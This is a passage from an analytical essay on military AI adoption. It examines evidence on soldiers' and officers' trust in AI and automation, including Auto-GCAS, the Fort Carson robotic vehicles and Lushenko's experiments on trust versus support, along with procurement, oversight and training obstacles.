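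In written answers, the soldiers wanted the AI to be at least 90 percent accurate in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100 percent accuracy for friendly forces and civilians. In a separate questionnaire, which only 22 soldiers completed, the average answer was that the AI should be 70 to 80 percent confident before a soldier acts on its output. But an AI that is 80 percent confident may be right much less than 80 percent of the time.

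Much of what worried the soldiers, including batteries, weather, weight and lost connections, had nothing to do with AI. They judged the weapon as a whole. Mezzacappa's (2025) slides for a defense industry conference, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, list the most frequent requests as simplicity, reliability and not slowing the unit down. Soldiers also wanted a kill switch, and one asked the engineers to "make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Testing only an algorithm's accuracy would not address most of these concerns.

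Some of the little evidence on both trust and use comes from an earlier trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. A platoon there operated armed robotic vehicles from inside crewed ones. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) found that the soldiers did many tasks manually and were slow to use the new technology, despite substantial training. The soldiers who drove the robots rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at about 1.6 on a scale from one to seven. Three of the four crews still scored at least 600 points out of 700 in live-fire gunnery.

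Low trust and low use went together here, as the distrust explanation predicts. But the vehicles had technical faults, and safety rules limited their speed in autonomous mode. A driver might take manual control because he distrusted the vehicle or because it was too slow. The gunners also gave the autonomous driving a low rating although they had never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suggested that the drivers had influenced them. A bad experience may therefore lower the trust of people who did not have it, and those people would weigh a test report against what the rest of the crew says.

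### What won over F-16 pilots

The Air Force has a longer history with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which pilots disliked at first. It takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. It protects pilots who have lost their bearings or passed out under high acceleration. Auto-GCAS is automation rather than AI in the current sense, but it takes more control than most decision-support systems do. Pilots can turn it off, so leaving it on is a form of reliance.

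ASASI's slides *Distrust of Automation* (2021) report that the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" during its development, which began in 1983 or earlier. The Air Force introduced it to the fleet in September 2014, according to Lachance's *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (2015). By February 2015 it had been credited with saving its first F-16, over Syria.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* to find out what had changed pilots' minds. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it rarely intervened when it was not needed. Its designers had ranked avoiding interference above avoiding collisions because they believed pilots would not accept a system that got in their way.

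The engineers based the design on an unusual kind of test. Pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort, and then rated their anxiety. The engineers used these flights to work out the latest moment at which pilots would pull up themselves, and the moment after which even the hardest pull-up would fail. They called the time between the two the "nuisance budget" and designed the system to act within it. Earlier designs had used height above the ground instead. Earlier warning systems had produced false alarms and depended on the pilot being conscious.

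The test pilots gave other reasons too. They had seen the system work in flight tests, and its designers expected it to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash that had happened before. Two arrows on the pilot's display moved together as the system prepared to act, so it did not surprise pilots. The maneuver, a wings-level pull-up at five times the force of gravity, was one pilots had learned in training.

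The West Point cadets read a claim about a system they could not examine, whereas the test pilots took part in the testing, and the system was changed in response to the results. That may be why the pilots' trust grew, although 15 interviews cannot isolate the cause. Test pilots also know far more about a new system than the squadrons that receive it.

The Air Force planned to follow ordinary pilots for four years after fielding. Ho, Sadler and colleagues conducted semistructured interviews with F-16 pilots in the first year, reported in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). Interviews can show why pilots say they trust a system, but logs of how often pilots turn it off would be better evidence of how much they rely on it.

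Newer research covers drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that researchers from the Air Force and two contractors found that one unreliable drone did not significantly reduce pilots' trust. This is mildly encouraging for the services, since one failure need not discredit a whole group of machines, but the study may have been too small to detect a drop. A Navy tactics instructor quoted in TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen* believes pilots will have to gain that trust by flying with the drones. His view agrees with what the soldiers and test pilots said about experience, but it is not a measurement of how experience affects trust.

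### Too much trust

More trust may not be progress. Lyons and colleagues wanted pilots to accept Auto-GCAS, but they also worried that pilots would come to believe it would always save them and fly more aggressively. The arrows that helped pilots anticipate the system could also show them how close to the ground they could safely get, so the same feature might both earn trust and encourage misuse. Lyons and colleagues raise this as a possibility and do not report that this happened.

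Over-reliance on automation contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Failures in the Patriot air-defense missile's automated tracking and identification helped cause both. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine errors, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Raising the crews' trust in the Patriot would not have prevented the accidents.

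Making systems more accurate does not remove the risk of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People have less reason to check an aid that is nearly always right. An aid that tests well may therefore make fewer errors, but each one may be more dangerous because people are more likely to miss it.

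The objection applies to using test results only to reassure people, not to testing itself. A useful report on the target-recognition aid gives separate success rates for day and fog, and should lead users to rely on the aid less in fog. The soldiers in the Armaments Center's surveys asked for this kind of information, including past failure rates in similar missions. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, likewise urge testers to study how people develop trust in a system, not only the system's properties. The published Army and Air Force studies do not yet show whether giving operators a system's failure rates improves their decisions about when to follow it.

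### Classifiers and language models

Testers can measure separate rates for day and fog because the aid is a classifier, which sorts each object into one of a few categories. They can show it thousands of images with known answers and count its errors under each condition. They can also check whether it is right 80 percent of the time when its confidence score is 80 percent.

A language model that summarizes intelligence or drafts courses of action is harder to test in this way. Its answers are open-ended, more than one may be acceptable, and a small change in the question can alter them. Testers would have to decide how to score a summary that contains twenty true statements but omits the most important one. Errors can also be hard to see. In 2023, Horowitz and Kahn gave the example of a model that cites a nonexistent article under a real author's name. An officer would learn little about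 a particular answer from a single accuracy figure for such a system.

The difference between testing language models and testing classifiers is one of degree. Testers can give a language model tasks with definite answers, such as extracting grid references from reports, and score it as they would a classifier. Classifiers, too, can fail on terrain or camouflage missing from the tests. But the more varied the work an officer gives a language model, the less its past error rate helps predict whether its next answer will be right.

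The West Point results are weak evidence of how officers will use chatbots. The cadets' adviser, which *Defense One* described as a chatbot, answered only "friendly" or "enemy", and in the easier rounds cadets could check its answer against the guide. A staff officer who receives a model's summary of two hundred reports can check it only by reading the reports herself.

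## Whether distrust or policy holds back adoption

If distrust held back adoption, one would expect officers to oppose adopting systems they do not trust. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports an experiment from October 2023 at the same two war colleges as the conjoint experiment, but this time Lushenko asked officers about support as well as trust. Officers supported one kind of AI more than they trusted it.

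### Four kinds of AI-enabled warfare

Lushenko varied the level of the decisions in which the military used AI and who oversaw the technology. Tactical decisions concern fighting on the battlefield, while strategic decisions concern the aims and overall course of a war. The combinations make four scenarios, and he gives each a name:

- "centaur" warfare: tactical decisions under human oversight, as when people control the machines that destroy an arms cache
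- "minotaur" warfare: tactical decisions under machine oversight, as when a machine directs a patrol of soldiers
- "mosaic" warfare: strategic decisions under human oversight, as when algorithms predict an enemy's next moves for a human staff
- "singleton" warfare: strategic decisions under machine oversight, in effect an AI general

Each officer read one randomly assigned scenario, or a baseline version that specified neither the level nor the oversight, and then rated both trust and support from one to five.

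Trust was 18.8 percent lower for the AI general than in the baseline group, and 10.5 percent lower for strategic AI under human oversight. If the baseline group averaged 3.5, as officers did in the conjoint experiment, those drops would put trust at about 2.8 and 3.1. The smaller drop is less certain because it was statistically significant when Lushenko compared the group averages, but not when he estimated the average marginal effect.

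Support for the AI general fell by 18.3 percent, almost as much as trust did. Officers gave the most support to minotaur warfare. That support differed from the baseline by about 6.5 percent, and Lushenko's wording suggests a rise, though he does not say so explicitly. Either way, officers supported minotaur warfare more than they trusted it, and the difference was statistically significant.

Officers' support for minotaur warfare, which puts machines in charge of people in combat, is surprising because officers in the conjoint experiment trusted full autonomy least. Lushenko attributes the support to officers' expectation that such systems will shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it, which senior leaders consider decisive against a strong enemy. That would explain why officers support a system they do not trust, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

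Lushenko also gives no sample size. If about a hundred officers took part, as in the conjoint experiment, each of the five groups had about twenty. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of 0.3 points between groups that small, and 6.5 percent of 3.5 is only about 0.2. The gap between trust and support is more reliable, because the same officers gave both ratings. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) published the article under the headline "The troubling evidence from the US military", which is a strong claim to base on one gap in one scenario.

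The experiment also casts doubt on Lushenko's later argument that officers' attitudes carry over from the battlefield to the war room. The minotaur and AI-general scenarios both had machine oversight and differed only in the level of decision-making, yet officers supported the AI general far less. Officers may weigh similar considerations at both levels and still reach different conclusions.

### Is it a paradox?

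Lushenko attributes the term "trust paradox" to "some scholars", and he is one of them. In October 2022, he and three colleagues surveyed 1,008 American adults for *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”* (Kreps, George and colleagues, 2023). Respondents rated descriptions of AI in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance and social media moderation, using a five-point scale for how much they supported each use and how much they trusted it.

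Support exceeded trust in all five areas. On a scale from zero to one, the gap was 0.054 for armed drones, 0.059 for police surveillance and 0.045 for social media moderation, each about 0.2 points on the original scale. The gap was similar whether a human or a machine was in control.

The gap between support and trust is consistent, but "paradox" is a strong word for it. For a car under full human control that was right 85 percent of the time, the estimated averages were about 3.3 for support and 3.1 for trust, both slightly above the midpoint. The public supported the technology a little more than it trusted it, but did not distrust it on average. These views are compatible, since a person can doubt that a system will always work and still think it better than the alternative.

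Kreps and colleagues proposed several reasons for the gap between support and trust, including fear of missing out, a belief that benefits outweigh risks, and optimism that the technology will improve. In a second experiment, these factors helped explain people's attitudes to AI that replaces human judgment in moderating social media. But they explained support and trust almost equally well, so they do not explain why the two differ. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment did not study the gap directly.

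Officers who felt that other countries' adoption of AI compelled the United States to follow tended to trust AI more, as did those who saw a moral obligation to use it abroad. Fear of falling behind may well make officers support AI, but if it also raises their trust, that fear alone cannot make them support AI without trusting it.

In a podcast with his colleagues, Lushenko gives a cultural explanation, saying that senior officers hear from military leaders that AI is "game-changing" and learn to support it. This is plausible in a hierarchy, but civilians who have never served also show a gap. Support can also be lower than other attitudes would suggest. When Lushenko surveyed Army chaplains about drones, he found that they could regard a use of drones as legitimate and still give it less support.

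Lushenko and Sparrow asked cadets about the four kinds of warfare in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024). They questioned the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. In his later article, Lushenko cites the cadet study as evidence that service members do not want to hand decisions over entirely to machines and want AI to comply with domestic and international law.

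On the podcast, Lushenko is more optimistic, concluding that "cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they now trust AI for strategic decisions. He gives no figures there, and cadets' present attitudes do not establish how training would change those attitudes. Sparrow is warier, saying that people who grow up with a technology may understand it better or may stop noticing its flaws. He also warns that plans for a new system can go wrong if the people introducing it do not know how its users feel about it.

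### Buying a system and using it

The officers in Lushenko's experiment were willing to support adopting AI that they trusted less, so distrust need not stop a service from approving or buying a system.

Pentagon contracts with technology companies that specialize in AI have grown exponentially since Maven began in 2017, and particularly since 2020, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, and Anduril, which makes autonomous systems, led the growth. This growth and the 378 uses of AI that GAO reported for February 2026 make it hard to argue that distrust has blocked adoption altogether.

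Neither figure shows how often anyone uses the systems. A contract is evidence that the department decided to buy something, and an inventory entry may describe a tool that thousands of people use every day or one that a single office is trying out. The figures also don't show how much AI the department would have bought if officers had trusted it more.

Distrust could do more damage after a unit receives an AI system. Lushenko writes that service members may be so skeptical that they keep intervening in the system's decisions and lose its benefit. For example, a battalion might run every video through its target-recognition aid and then have an analyst watch all the footage anyway. The usage log would show full adoption, but the aid would have saved no time. The second viewing is good judgment if the aid is poor, but it duplicates work if the aid is reliable.

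Orders also make it harder to infer trust from use. When a commander makes a system such as Maven part of the staff's routine, the number of users mainly shows how many people are following orders. An officer who has to open the system each morning may still ignore its recommendations. Voluntary use is better evidence of trust, but only if the user has a real alternative, which the controllers who called for Reapers often lacked.

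Ordered and voluntary use are also hard to separate. Lushenko points out that leaders set norms their subordinates follow, and that people sometimes trust a system because they have watched others use it. A captain whose colonel is enthusiastic about a new chatbot may use it without being ordered to. The same pressure could affect her survey answers, so high stated trust and high use could appear together without one causing the other.

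No published study appears to have measured trust across several military units and compared it with how much each unit used a system. The Fort Carson trial recorded both trust and use, but in only one platoon. The last step in the distrust explanation, that officers' attitudes affect adoption across the force, is therefore untested.

### The case for letting operators decide

Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and defense official now at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks operators' trust should decide whether a system goes ahead. Plummer (2025) argues in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that "trustworthy AI" will turn out differently depending on who defines it. If engineers define it, they will emphasize security and laboratory testing, and may produce systems that are secure but brittle. If lawyers and compliance officers do,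 they will emphasize explainable decisions and human control, and adoption will stay low. Operators will want a reliable, easy-to-use system that keeps working in the field.

He proposes judging a system by whether it works with a weak or broken connection, whether it reduces its user's mental load, whether a unit can connect it to its other command-post systems without engineering expertise, and whether it fails gracefully. A system could have an excellent accuracy score and meet none of these criteria, which are close to what soldiers told the Army's researchers they wanted.

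Plummer also says that AI programs can pass most major reviews without meaningful input from operators. He wants Congress to require an assessment of operators' trust before a system enters production or deployment. Under his proposal, units would get money and authority to test systems in the field and report problems directly to the companies that make the systems. The department's chief digital and AI officer would settle conflicts between technical, legal and operational demands.

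Plummer writes that under the operators' definition, trust is "measured by adoption and diffusion". If so, low adoption is the same thing as low trust, and distrust cannot explain it. His examples do not separate trust from adoption either. He mentions radios that passed every laboratory test and then overheated in the field. Soldiers who left such a radio behind had judged it correctly and needed a better one.

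His argument nonetheless shows that distrust and process can both be part of the explanation. In his account, a slow procurement system optimized for its own reviews delivers equipment that operators have good reason to distrust, and they then leave it unused. Asking operators earlier would address both problems. It would also add another review to a process he considers too slow, so the gain would depend on whether the new assessment replaced older requirements or was added to them.

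### Oversight and speed

Officers in Lushenko's conjoint experiment trusted regulated systems more, and Lushenko adds that this held even when the AI was expected to make the mission more successful. If officers act on that trust, a department that cuts reviews to deliver systems faster could make its officers slower to use those systems.

Concern about blame may be part of the reason. Lushenko suggests that approval by political authorities can shield commanders when accidents happen. Plummer faults the compliance approach for this, saying it does more to ensure that someone can take the blame than to win wars. But an officer who will answer for a strike has good reason to want someone else to approve the system first. That approval might make her more willing to use the system without making it any more reliable. Oversight would then raise adoption but leave trust poorly calibrated.

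The experiment compared regulation with no regulation, which no one is proposing. The department's Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, and officers may never learn of a waiver. Officers also cared little whether the regulation was American or international. In an experiment by Kreps and colleagues, civilians likewise cared little whether government, industry or users regulated an AI system. The department could probably drop a duplicate review without losing much trust, as long as officers still believed that somebody was checking.

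The department's January 2026 strategy prioritizes speed. The best argument for this comes from the evidence on trust. Soldiers said they wanted direct experience of a weapon before relying on it, and they cannot get that while the system is under review. The Air Force took about three decades to bring its collision-avoidance system from development to the F-16 fleet. An AI model that took even three years to field would be badly out of date when it reached users. Although Plummer emphasizes trust, he also fears that adversaries who accept more risk will seize the initiative.

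Faster purchasing helps only if the early experience is good. Distrust can spread within a crew, as it seems to have done at Fort Carson, and a rushed system could make a whole unit reluctant to use the improved version that follows. Faster purchasing would also do little for systems that units already own but do not use.

### Staff, training and connections

Some obstacles have little to do with trust or rules. When the Pentagon's chief AI office was less than two years old, Lushenko noted reports that it was short of money and people, and in February 2026 most posts in its responsible AI team were still empty. Reviews can be slow because the rules require too much or because there are too few people to do them. Waiving requirements would speed up reviews in either case, but if the problem is staffing, hiring reviewers would speed them up while keeping the checks.

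Training is another limit on adoption. Lushenko describes three approaches in military education: a single lesson on AI for everyone, electives that a few officers choose, and AI material spread through a whole course. The Army War College uses the last approach, which needs expert teachers and time taken from other subjects. He considers it unclear how well any of the three works.

Better training might not raise trust. More educated officers in Lushenko's experiment trusted AI less, although he did not assign education at random, so something else about those officers may explain it. In one War College exercise, a group of students planned without AI, another used it to check for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. Lushenko concluded from comparing them that officers need enough expertise to recognize when the AI is wrong. Officers with that expertise would reject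 more of its bad advice, which would be an improvement in practice but might look like declining trust in a survey.

Adoption also depends on the equipment around the AI. If a target-recognition aid relies on a distant server, a battalion cannot use it while the enemy is jamming its connection, however much the staff trust it. If the department knew only that the battalion had stopped using the aid, it could not tell whether the staff distrusted it, had lost the one sergeant who knew how to run it, or had no signal.
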